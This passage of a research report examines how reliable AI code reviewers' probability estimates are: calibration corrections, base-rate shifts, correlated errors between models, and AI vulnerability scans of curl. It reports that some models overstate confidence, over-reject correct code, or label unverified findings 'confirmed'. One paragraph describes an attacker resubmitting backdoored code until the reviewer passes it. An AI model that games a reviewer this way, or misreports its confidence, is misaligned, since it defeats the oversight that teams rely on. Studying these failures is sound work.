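The pass rate performs best, but it is the only method that runs the programs against the tests, so we can infer little from its result about the model's ability to judge code.

The researchers then used the probe to decide when a model should discard its program and write another, up to five times. This lowered the share of programs that passed in five of six comparisons. The HumanEval part had only 31 problems, so the drops of 3 to 10 percentage points there amount to one to three problems. On 155 harder problems, the pass rate fell slightly for two models and rose for the one that had started with the lowest rate. The probe often flagged correct programs, and the replacements were sometimes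 wrong.

Rewriting until a program passed the tests raised the pass rate every time, by 6 to 26 percentage points. But those tests also determined the pass rate, so rewriting could hardly have lowered it. A team whose tests are incomplete would gain less. The study suggests using an easily computed uncertainty score to decide when to run a more demanding check, rather than to replace that check.

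### Confidence that one's own code is secure

Siddiq and colleagues also tested scores that do not require knowing the outcome. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote 36,000 programs for 100 tasks prone to security flaws. Between 5% and 17% of the programs were secure, depending on the model and setting.

The models' stated confidence was much too high, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.25 for Gemini and 0.41 for Qwen. Token probabilities, available only for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, had an ECE of about 0.80. Asking the models to list possible weaknesses before stating a number lowered ECE to as little as 0.07 at the settings with the most randomness. But GPT-4o-mini's Brier score at the most random setting was 0.12, which is worse than the 0.107 it would have scored by always stating its 12% success rate.

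The wording of the question may explain part of the overconfidence. The researchers told the model to assume that the code worked, but counted every program that failed a functional test as insecure. Suppose 40% of programs work, and 80% of those are secure. A model that answers 80% would be correct, but its answer would be compared with a success rate of 32%. Confidence that the code worked was not affected by this mismatch, but it was still badly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.42 and 0.78.

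The models did worse when they had to fix 125 real vulnerabilities inside existing projects. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.70 and 0.73. In 70% to 83% of all cases, the model wrote an insecure fix and gave it at least an 80% chance of being secure.

### Judging code that another model wrote

None of these studies tested a current AI reviewer, and in all of them the models rated their own output. Spiess and colleagues used models now several generations old, Lin and colleagues used open models mostly released by 2024, and Rakasi and colleagues used models small enough to run on a laptop. Two of the three models in the security study are lightweight versions that newer ones have replaced.

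Reviewing differs from self-assessment in ways that could help or hurt. A model that overlooked a special case while writing code may overlook it again while checking, but a different reviewer might catch it. However, that reviewer has to infer what the author intended. The base rates also differ, since the models in these studies often failed on 30% to 70% of tasks, while roughly one in ten changes in an established project is defective.

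Few published results show how well calibrated leading models are when they judge other people's code. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which concerns judging in general, cites evidence that language-model judges are overconfident. It also cites ConfidenceBench, a benchmark that scores the stated probabilities of leading models. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for code generation, reports that its language-model judge tends to score plausible-looking but buggy code too high. The most direct evidence is in *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026).

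Researchers asked GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3 and Mistral-medium-3.5 for the probability that a patch would fail its tests. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, wrote the patches for 360 issues in Python projects. Each issue had one patch that passed and one that failed, so the base rate was 50%. The reviewers saw the issue, the whole patch and the code around it, but could not run anything.

The experiment tested whether the stated probability depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. In one version of the prompt, accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one were equally serious errors. In the other, accepting a bad patch was ten times as serious, so the prompt set the threshold for rejection at a failure probability of 1/11, or about 9.1%. The patch and the evidence were identical in both versions, so the stated probability should have stayed the same. Instead, it changed by 14 to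 17 percentage points on average, rising in some cases and falling in others.

Much of that movement is noise, because asking the same question twice also gives different numbers. The policy added only 2 to 7 points to this variation, and for DeepSeek the addition could be zero. A single stated probability is therefore imprecise, whatever its calibration. One way the policy can affect the answer is that the model repeats the policy's threshold as its probability. In cases where a second model had found no problem, Mistral gave the exact threshold 37 times out of 80 when the prompt contained it, and never when the prompt did not.

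Kudum and colleagues report the penalty per issue for acting on these probabilities, which sets a lower limit on the miscalibration. Rejecting both patches for an issue carries a penalty of 1. Applying the 9.1% threshold to GPT-5.5's probabilities gave a penalty of 3.53 per issue. If GPT-5.5 rejected no good patches, it must have accepted 35% of the bad ones to reach that penalty, which would make 26% of its accepted patches bad. If it rejected some good ones, the share is higher. At least 26% of the patches to which GPT-5.5 gave less than a 9.1% chance of failing therefore failed. The same calculation gives at least 20% for Mistral, 19% for DeepSeek and 11% for Grok.

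These figures apply to the prompt with unequal costs. When the prompt set equal costs, the reviewers gave a probability below 9.1% to at most 2.25% of patches. That avoided most of the expensive mistakes, but a team could automatically approve almost no patches.

### Adding a second opinion

The same study also combined two models. The reviewer stated a probability without seeing any costs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as a monitor, scored the patch separately. A formula then merged the two:

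q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + a₁·z₁ + a₂·z₂)))

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the log-odds of the two scores, and the researchers fitted *b*, *a*₁ and *a*₂ on patches from other projects. This is Platt scaling with two inputs. If the second model's score only duplicates the first's, it adds no information.

For DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral, the monitor's score alone had a better Brier score than the reviewer's score or the two combined. For GPT-5.5, the combination was best, but the gain was small and uncertain.

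When wrongly accepting a patch counted as much as wrongly rejecting one, the combined systems accepted 58% to 68% of the patches. Their published losses imply that 37% to 44% of the accepted patches failed, compared with 50% if they had accepted patches at random, so they were weak at telling passing patches from failing ones. The task was hard because both patches in each pair tried to solve the same issue. Some correct patches may also have failed an overly strict test.

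*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models reviewing their own code with models reviewing another model's code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each solution without running it and returned either the original or a corrected version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before | Passed after | Fixed | Broken |
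| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

In one study, GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions when it reviewed them but made Claude's worse, so having a different model review the code was not enough to make the review useful. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's 10 failing solutions but broke 13 of the 106 that worked. When most code is already correct, even a modest rate of false alarms can outweigh the real finds. The study collected no probabilities, and its results don't separate the ability to spot a bug from the ability to fix it.

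### Models trained to judge code

Developers can train a model specifically to judge code instead of prompting a general one. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to find the one fully correct program in a list of two to five without running any of the programs. A model got a reward of 1 for choosing the right program and 0 otherwise.

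The best 14-billion-parameter model chose the correct program 88% of the time on new problems, compared with about 32% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 67% when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests. Such subtle faults are closer to what a reviewer sees in practice. The model could also rely on exactly one program in the list being correct. A reviewer usually has only one version of a change, with no such guarantee, and needs a probability for that version. Choosing the best of several programs does not provide that probability.

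Benchmark training may not carry over to real development either. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a small model that scores the full record of a coding agent's work. Versions trained only on benchmark data had an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48 on real outcomes, slightly worse than guessing. Training on whether developers merged the agent's changes raised this to 0.58, and training on whether the code survived raised it to 0.69.

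Those labels were available for only about 4% to 6% of the recorded work. To use the rest, OpenHands also trained the model to recognize 24 features of the agent's behavior, such as misunderstanding the request. An AUC of 0.69 does not show whether the scores are calibrated, and surviving code can still contain an undiscovered bug.

### Running a test to check a suspicion

The reviewers in these experiments only read code, but many deployed ones can also run it. If a reviewer suspects a bug, it can write a test that should fail if the bug is real. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the probability. Let *s* be the probability before the test, *h* the chance that the test fails if the bug is real, and *f* the chance that it fails even though there is no bug. After a failure, the probability of a bug is

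s·h / (s·h + (1 − s)·f)

Suppose *s* is 30%, *h* is 70% and *f* is 5%. A failed test raises the probability of a bug to about 86%, and a passed test lowers it to about 12%. It doesn't fall to zero after a passed test because the test may have used an input that doesn't trigger the bug.

The result depends heavily on *f*. A model that has misread the author's intention may repeat the mistake in its test, which then fails on correct code. If that happens 30% of the time, a failed test raises the probability only to 50%. A program that crashes or leaks a password is stronger evidence, since few authors intend either. For other bugs, a team would have to estimate *h* and *f* from past suspicions that people investigated, including those the tests did not confirm.

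## What happens when the project, language or bug rate changes

Platt curves and the failure rates in Bayes' rule both come from past cases, so they give the right probabilities for new code only if it resembles the old code. Because a young project has few past cases of its own, *Studying Just-In-Time Defect Prediction using Cross-Project Models* (Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues, 2015) examines predictors trained on other projects.

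The share of defective changes varies widely between projects. In the data used in *Does chronology matter in JIT defect prediction?* (Jahanshahi, Jothimani and colleagues, 2021), it was 5% in Mozilla, 14% in Eclipse's Java tools and 25% in the database PostgreSQL.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Reviewer B, from the example with 100 changes, gave a 60% probability of a defect to 9 of the 10 defective changes and 6 of the 90 sound ones. Suppose a team uses it on another project, where only 2% of changes are defective, and it still gives that probability to 90% of defective changes and 6.7% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 changes, it would give a 60% probability to 18 of the 20 defective ones and about 65 of the 980 sound ones. Only 18 of those 83 changes, or about 22%, would be defective, rather than 60%.

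The general correction uses odds, which are *p* / (1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a defect after seeing a score are the odds given by the base rate, multiplied by how many times more often defective changes get that score than sound ones do. If this multiplier is the same in both projects, the team can divide out the old base rate *r*₁ and put in the new one, *r*₂:

new odds = old odds · [r₂ / (1 − r₂)] / [r₁ / (1 − r₁)]

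For example, suppose a score of 50% was fitted on a project where 10% of changes are defective, and is then used on one where 2% are. The score's odds are 1, and the base-rate odds fall from 1/9 to 1/49. Multiplying the score's odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old gives 9/49, a probability of about 16%. Scores rise when the new project has a higher defect rate, so a score of 10% fitted at Mozilla's rate becomes about 41% at PostgreSQL's.

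The same arithmetic reverses the effect of rebalanced training data, so a team with a Platt curve can keep *a* and change only *b*, by about −1.7 in the first example.

The new base rate is often unknown, since nobody has yet labeled the new project's changes. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a way to estimate it from the scores alone. The method starts with the old base rate, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. In tests on artificial data, with a classifier trained on equal numbers of both classes, the estimate averaged 21.4% when the true rate was 20%, but 14.7% when it was 10%. An error of that size matters for code review, where defects are usually rare.

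### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that defective changes and sound changes each still produce the same spread of scores as before. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* warns that base-rate corrections may fail when this assumption is false. A new project may have subtler bugs, which get lower scores, or sound code that looks suspicious because it follows unusual conventions. The scores can also shift with the task, as they did when Spiess and colleagues applied a correction fitted on single lines to whole functions.

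Suppose, in the project with 2% defective changes, reviewer B gives the high score to 13.3% of sound changes instead of 6.7%. About 131 sound changes get the high score, along with the 18 defective ones, so the probability that a change with that score is defective is 12%. The formula would still give 22%.

Estimating the base rate from the scores makes matters worse here. Reviewer B now gives the high score to about 15% of all changes, almost the same share as in the old project. The estimated defect rate would therefore stay at about 10%, and the score would stay at 60%. Someone has to inspect a sample of the project's changes, because the scores alone cannot show whether it has more bugs or more false alarms.

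### Calibration within overlapping groups

A score can also become wrong when the mix of code shifts. Suppose that among changes with a 30% score, 20% of the Python changes and 60% of the Rust changes are defective. If three-quarters of these changes are in Python, the score is calibrated overall. If the split later becomes half Python and half Rust, 40% of the changes with that score will be defective.

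Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that prevents this. It asks for calibration within every group *g* on a chosen list:

P(Y = 1 | stated probability = s, case in group g) = s

The groups can overlap, so the same program may count as Rust, long and complex. A score that met this requirement for Python and Rust would stay calibrated for any mix of the two, as long as the relationship between score and outcome didn't change within either language. Lin and colleagues use a related idea in their separate curves for similar cases.

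*Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) tested the idea on programs written by Qwen3 Coder, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1-Distill, with 20 to 32 billion parameters each. The tasks came from LiveCodeBench (1,055 Python problems), MultiPL-E (2,952 tasks in 18 languages) and McEval (1,707 tasks in 40 languages). Each model wrote ten programs per task, and a program counted as correct if it passed all its tests. The raw confidence was the normalized total token probability of the whole output, including the model's reasoning.

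They compared four corrections that use groups based on language, length and complexity:

- **Linear regression** predicts correctness from the raw score and group membership.
- **Logistic regression** does the same with an S-shaped curve.
- **Grouped histogram binning** finds the combination of group and score range with the largest error, shifts those scores, and repeats.
- **Grouped linear binning** uses wider, overlapping score ranges, fits a curve like Platt's in each, and stops when separate validation data show no further improvement.

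The two regressions correct only the average score within each group, while the binning methods aim to meet the full requirement. The table gives skill scores for the eight combinations of model and benchmark that had usable results.

| Correction | Average skill | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.73 | −2.07 | −0.08 |
| Platt scaling | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Linear regression with groups | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
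| Logistic regression with groups | 0.15 | −0.09 | 0.73 |
| Grouped histogram binning | −0.30 | −1.86 | 0.41 |
| Grouped linear binning | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

Campos and colleagues report improvements in skill of 1.03 over raw scores and 0.37 over ordinary calibration. Averaged over all eight combinations, grouped linear binning gains about 1.07 over raw scores but only 0.20 over Platt scaling. Grouped histogram binning did worse than Platt scaling in seven of the eight combinations. Grouping can fit chance patterns in small groups, which the wider ranges and the validation data are meant to reduce.

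Grouping by language helped more than either of the other two groupings did on its own. For Qwen3 Coder's Rust programs in McEval, the typical gap between score and pass rate was about 75 percentage points before correction (an average squared gap of 0.556). Platt scaling fitted on all languages together reduced the typical gap to 50 points, and grouped linear binning reduced it to 19.

The highest skill in the table, 0.76 for GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, probably overstates how well these methods can judge code. Most failures in that case were outputs with no executable code. Grouping outputs by code length can identify many of these without any information about bugs.

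Each group also needs enough labeled data. If 5% of a team's 1,000 labeled changes are in Rust, and 10% of those are defective, the team's correction for Rust is based on only five defective changes. Groups that nobody listed are not protected at all.

### Drift over time

Even within one project, predictions based on old data get worse as the code and its developers change. McIntosh and Kamei (2018), in *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?*, studied 37,524 changes to Qt and OpenStack. The AUC and Brier scores of just-in-time models, which predict whether a change will introduce a bug, became considerably worse one year after training. The importance of features such as the size of a change also fluctuated. McIntosh and Kamei recommend retraining on data from the last three months.

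Label errors may explain part of the decline. For *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (2021), Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles manually checked the 1,880 OpenStack bug reports behind those labels. They found that 29.1% did not describe bugs and that 11.3% described bugs caused by something outside the project, such as a change in another company's software. When they removed the bugs with outside causes, the models still lost predictive power after a year, but they lost less.

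Jahanshahi and colleagues found no loss of performance over time in four other projects, though the importance of features again shifted. But they used a different type of model and undersampled the training data, which inflates predicted probabilities from the start. These results also rest on AUC and Brier scores, neither of which isolates calibration.

Retraining on the last three months of changes is hard to combine with a long outcome window. If a team waits six months for bugs to surface, its newest fully labeled changes are six months old. The team could use older changes to fit the shape of the calibration curve and recent ones to check whether the base rate has moved, but the recent bug count will miss bugs not yet found.

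### When the reviewing model changes

Updating the reviewing model can immediately make an existing correction wrong. The Platt curve described earlier lowers a stated 90% to about 60% because the model was overconfident. If the next version is right 90% of the time when it states 90%, the old curve will still lower that accurate probability to about 60%.

Models can differ greatly in how often they reject correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. If 10% of designs were buggy and a model caught them all, its rejections would be right 85% of the time with a 2% false-alarm rate and 16% of the time with a 59% rate.

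A team can keep a set of code changes with known outcomes and test each new model version on it before switching. The changes should be recent, because a newer model may have been trained on the bug fixes that followed older ones. If the model is hosted, the provider may switch versions without the team knowing. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) could record which model each review requested but not which version the provider ran.

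### From human-written to AI-written code

A move to AI-written code can change both the base rate of bugs and the spread of the reviewer's scores. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites studies that found more security problems in AI-written code than in human-written code. The kinds of bugs may also differ. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites a study that identified ten bug patterns in AI-written code that differ from those in human-written code. The odds correction can adjust for a higher bug rate but not for a new kind of bug that the reviewer tends to miss.

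AI reviewers may also judge human-written and AI-written code differently. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared how many programs a model judged correct with how many passed their tests, and found that model judges underestimated the correctness of human-written code in Java and Python. A correction fitted on human-written changes would partly compensate for that underestimate, and could then make the reviewer too lenient on AI-written changes. A team that records who or what wrote each change can also calibrate separately for each kind of author.

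### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

A model that reviews its own code, or code from a similar model, may miss a bug because of the same misunderstanding that caused it. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents should replace human reviewers, acknowledges this risk and proposes requiring several agents to agree. How much that helps depends on how often the agents miss the same bugs.

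Suppose 10% of changes are defective, and each of two reviewers passes 20% of defective changes and 90% of sound ones. A pass from one reviewer lowers the chance of a defect to 2.4%. If the reviewers' errors are independent, a pass from both lowers it to about 0.5%. But if the second reviewer misses 60% of the defects that the first one missed, a pass from both lowers it only to about 1.6%, three times as high.

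Evidence from several kinds of task suggests that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even from different companies, so a second opinion from a better model is not necessarily more independent.

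*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems in five languages. The programs failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, especially on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all five programs, voting achieved only 24% of that possible gain.

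Coding agents, which can run and revise their programs, show the same problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately implemented the same missile-defense specification. Agents from several companies wrote 48 programs that passed an initial screen. On 429 of a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs contained the same geometric mistake: they used the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

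Majority votes among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the original average, and a vote removes errors that only one program makes. Almost a third of the possible trios still failed on some inputs because at least two of the three programs were wrong on the same input.

These experiments compare code authors with each other, but a model may notice a mistake when reviewing code that it made when writing it. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs that a formal method had proved vulnerable. They flagged 70 and missed the other 19 (21%), but the result does not show whether a different model would have missed fewer.

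*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) did compare the two arrangements, but on logic, mathematics and knowledge questions rather than code. The researchers measured how much more often an answer was right once a checking model had accepted it. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked an unrelated model's. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models.

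Song's experiment is closer to code review, with 150 errors planted in AI-written programs and documents. When the same model did two reviews, both reviews found 52% of the errors that at least one found, compared with 37% to 46% when different models did them. One review by the model that wrote the work and one by another model found 56.7% of the errors, while two by the model that wrote the work found 42.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the benefit may come from the outside model's skill rather than from using different models. Song has no raw model output for any of the same-model reviews, so their records remain unverified. A different model can also be a worse reviewer, as GPT-5.5 was for Claude's programs in Xiang and colleagues' experiment.

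A team can avoid assuming that two models make errors independently by grouping the changes both models approved and counting how many later prove defective.

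## What a clean review says about undiscovered vulnerabilities

Counting the approved changes that later prove defective works best for bugs that show up within weeks or months. A vulnerability can stay hidden for decades because ordinary users may never trigger it. A clean review makes it more likely, but not certain, that the code has no vulnerabilities. A short calculation shows how much the probability increases.

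### The chance that nothing remains

Suppose that code of a certain kind contains λ vulnerabilities on average, and that the number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, unrelated events. The chance of exactly *n* flaws is then e^(−λ) · λⁿ / n!. Suppose also that the reviewer finds each flaw with probability *r*, independently of the others, so it misses all *n* with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Adding up over every possible *n* gives the chance that the reviewer finds nothing:

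P(clean review) = Σₙ e^(−λ) · (λⁿ / n!) · (1 − r)ⁿ = e^(−λr)

Code with no flaws has probability e^(−λ) and, if the reviewer raises no false alarms, always gets a clean review. Dividing one by the other gives

P(no flaws | clean review) = e^(−λ) / e^(−λr) = e^(−λ(1 − r))

False alarms don't change this result if they are equally likely in flawed and sound code. The reviewer misses λ(1 − r) flaws on average.

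| Code | λ | r | No flaws before review | No flaws left after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small change | 0.05 | 0.6 | 95% | 98% |
| Small change | 0.05 | 0.9 | 95% | 99.5% |
| Large codebase, reported flaws fixed | 20 | 0.9 | about 0% | 14% |
| Large codebase, reported flaws fixed | 20 | 0.99 | about 0% | 82% |

For the small change in the first row, the review removes about 60% of the risk. But the 98% is high mainly because the change is small. Even a reviewer that never found anything would leave the figure at a reassuring 95%.

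The large codebase would almost never get a clean review at first. With 20 flaws on average and a 90% detection rate, the reviewer reports about 18. If the team fixes them all without adding new ones, an average of 2 remain, and the chance that none remain is e^(−2), or about 14%. Under the Poisson assumption, that chance is the same however many flaws the reviewer reported. To raise it to 95%, the reviewer would have to find about 99.7% of the flaws.

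Both inputs are estimates, and errors in them matter more for large codebases. If the true λ is twice the estimate, the probability drops only from 98% to 96% for the small change, but from 14% to 2% for the codebase.

A surprisingly clean result can also mean that the review failed. Suppose one run in 100 hits an error, reads none of the files and reports no problems. For a codebase with 20 expected flaws, a working reviewer would return a clean result about once in 66 million runs, so a clean result almost certainly comes from a failed run.

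### Hard flaws stay hidden in repeated reviews

The formula treats every flaw as equally easy to find. It is still accurate for a single review if *r* is the true average across easy and hard flaws, but it becomes very inaccurate when a team repeats the review.

For example, suppose the codebase has on average 18 easy flaws, which the reviewer always finds, and 2 hard ones, which it never finds. After the first review and the fixes, the chance that nothing remains is 14%, as before. The team then runs the reviewer again and gets a clean result. The chance is still 14%, because any remaining flaw is one the reviewer never finds. It would have risen to 82% if the second review had an independent 90% chance of finding each remaining flaw.

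Code that people have searched thoroughly is probably closer to this example than to the formula. SecurityWeek quotes the security firm Aisle on curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data. Aisle says the easy bugs are long gone and the rest are hard to find, in places such as old protocol paths and forgotten parts of the code. A different reviewer helps only if it is better at finding the flaws that the first one struggles with, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that models often struggle with the same ones.

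Detection rates measured on known flaws have a related bias, because such tests leave out the flaws that nobody has found yet.

Flaws also come in clusters, since a programmer who misunderstands a rule may break it repeatedly. For the same average number of flaws, clustering makes it more likely that the code has none. But it also makes finding several flaws in a review a reason to expect more, which the Poisson model rules out.

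### Attackers and authors adapt

The chance that an ordinary bug causes harm depends on how often users happen to trigger it. An attacker instead looks for a flaw the reviewer missed and sets up the conditions it needs. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes an example on the blog daniel.haxx.se. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The server has to pause an upload of about 135 kilobytes, send part of a response and then reset the transfer, and several details of the victim's system have to match. Stenberg thinks a successful attack is unlikely. But because normal use would hardly ever produce that sequence, years of trouble-free use were weak evidence that curl had no such flaw.

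Stenberg has noticed that as soon as curl announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, researchers give them to AI models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. Attackers can do the same, so a flaw that a review missed may later become easier to find.

A malicious author can also test a change on the reviewer before submitting it. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of hidden backdoors, and an attacker with access to the same reviewer writes 20 versions, each with an independent 10% chance of passing. The attacker has an 88% chance of finding at least one version that passes, and submits it. Someone relying on the reviewer's past record would put the chance of a backdoor getting a clean review at only 10%.

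Honest authors can also weaken the evidence that a clean review provides. If a coding assistant revises its work until the reviewer has no more comments, it will fix many real flaws, but those that remain will be ones the reviewer cannot detect. A final clean review by the same reviewer therefore adds little evidence that the code is safe. A calibration curve fitted before authors started working this way would no longer apply, and because serious vulnerabilities are rare, a team might need years of data to notice.

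### Vulnerability detection from 2024 to 2026

How close real reviewers come to detection rates of 60% or 90% depends on the model and the code. Two years ago, models did poorly on realistic data. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions. They removed duplicates, used stricter labeling rules than earlier datasets and tested models only on code newer than their training examples. Later audits still found label errors. StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68% on the older BigVul dataset but only 3% on PrimeVul. Training it on PrimeVul raised that to 18%. Its accuracy was 97%, but labeling every function benign would have been just as accurate.

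Ding and colleagues also measured how many vulnerabilities each model missed when it could flag at most 0.5% of the benign functions. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 missed about 90%. The test set contained 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 benign ones, so at that setting the model found about 72 vulnerabilities and raised up to 126 false alarms. A clean result therefore lowered the chance that a function was vulnerable only slightly, from 2.7% to 2.4%.

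The models also had trouble telling a vulnerable function from its fixed version, which often differs by only a line or two. StarCoder2 labeled both versions correctly in 2.3% of 564 pairs. GPT-4 did no better than random guessing, even when the researchers asked it to reason step by step.

Small and open models still have difficulty when given only part of a program. In *SecCodePRM* (2026), GPT-oss-120B had relatively high precision on these fragments but only moderate recall. A much smaller model, trained specifically on code security, had the best F1.

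Current reviewers can search a whole repository and run code, and the most useful evidence about them comes from real projects. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that AI tools from Aisle, Zeropath and OpenAI led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the 8 to 10 months before May 2026. Probably a dozen or more of the findings were confirmed vulnerabilities. Curl's developers had already been using conventional analyzers and automated testing for years.

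Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that by May 2026 outsiders were sending curl more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that the quality of the reports was higher than ever. The invented vulnerabilities that AI tools used to produce have almost disappeared since the spring.

Even so, curl's maintainers confirmed fewer than half of the vulnerabilities claimed in two large AI scans of curl. Someone with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ran the first scan in May 2026. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service for open-source projects, ran the second in November. The table shows how the maintainers judged the claims.

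| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Not bugs, or wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

In the November scan, 41 of the 45 findings (91%) were real problems, but only 5 (11%) were vulnerabilities. If the scanner had given each finding a 90% probability, it would have been well calibrated for "this is a real problem" and badly overconfident for "this is a vulnerability". Part of the gap arose because the maintainers had recently raised their threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities. One finding had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

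The May report labeled its five claims "confirmed", although only the AI had confirmed them. It also listed about 20 ordinary bugs, hardly any of which were false alarms. The model was much better at recognizing bugs than at judging whether an attacker could exploit them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on whether Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than earlier models. The review dates from June, two months after Anthropic restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability. It separates finding a vulnerability from writing an exploit, a working attack that uses one. On a combination of about 15 benchmarks, mostly about exploits, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

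The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organizations, the number of newly recorded high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for vulnerability searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that could still distinguish between the leading models.

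Epoch AI concluded that the model was probably better at finding flaws because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying the most important ones. Testing a possible flaw with an exploit improves precision but gives no information about flaws the model never flagged. Attackers can also use the model's better exploit writing, which makes each missed flaw more dangerous.

### Finding more flaws and knowing how many remain

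The May report on curl stated that the scan had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, but the code did contain one. curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) describes how every version from 7.44.0 to 8.21.0 has a use-after-free error, which means the program uses memory it has already released. The flaw had been there since 2015, and a researcher reported it on August 5, three months after the scan. It was a low-severity flaw in a rarely used feature.

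Many other flaws were found in the same period. The release closest to the scan was version 8.20.0, from April 29. An earlier copy of curl's page for that release lists 18 known vulnerabilities, while curl's current table lists 46. If the scanned code had roughly the same flaws, the scan found about 1 in 46, or 2%. This is a crude estimate, since the developers may have fixed some of the 46 before the scan. The true rate could also be lower, because other flaws may still be undiscovered. Curl was also an unusually hard test, because other AI tools had already found the easier bugs.

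The same table lists no known vulnerabilities for the newest release, 8.23.0. This is partly because the project publishes full details of a vulnerability only when it ships the fix, so a new release normally starts at zero and its count rises with later releases. Version 8.22.0, released on September 2, already has 21.

Stenberg asked in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) how a project could tell that it was running out of bugs. One possible sign is that the age of newly found vulnerabilities falls toward zero, because tools that could find nearly everything would leave only recently added flaws to discover. Another is an eventual drop in the number of bug fixes. At the end of April, neither figure had started to fall for curl, and Stenberg concluded that the project was not close to zero bugs.

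Both signs also depend on how hard people are looking. In July 2026, curl's maintainers took a break and accepted no vulnerability reports, so the count for that month was zero whatever the state of the code. When a stronger model arrives, the number of discoveries jumps even if the code has been improving. A forecast based on past discovery rates would have missed both changes.

A team can also estimate the number of remaining flaws by comparing two reviewers' findings. Suppose each reviewer finds 20 flaws, including 10 that both find. Each found half of the other's flaws, which suggests a detection rate of 50% and a total of 40 flaws. Together they found 30, so about 10 remain. This again assumes independence. In the example with 18 easy flaws and 2 hard ones, both reviewers would find the same 18, and the team would estimate that none remain.

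### What the Exploit Prediction Scoring System predicts

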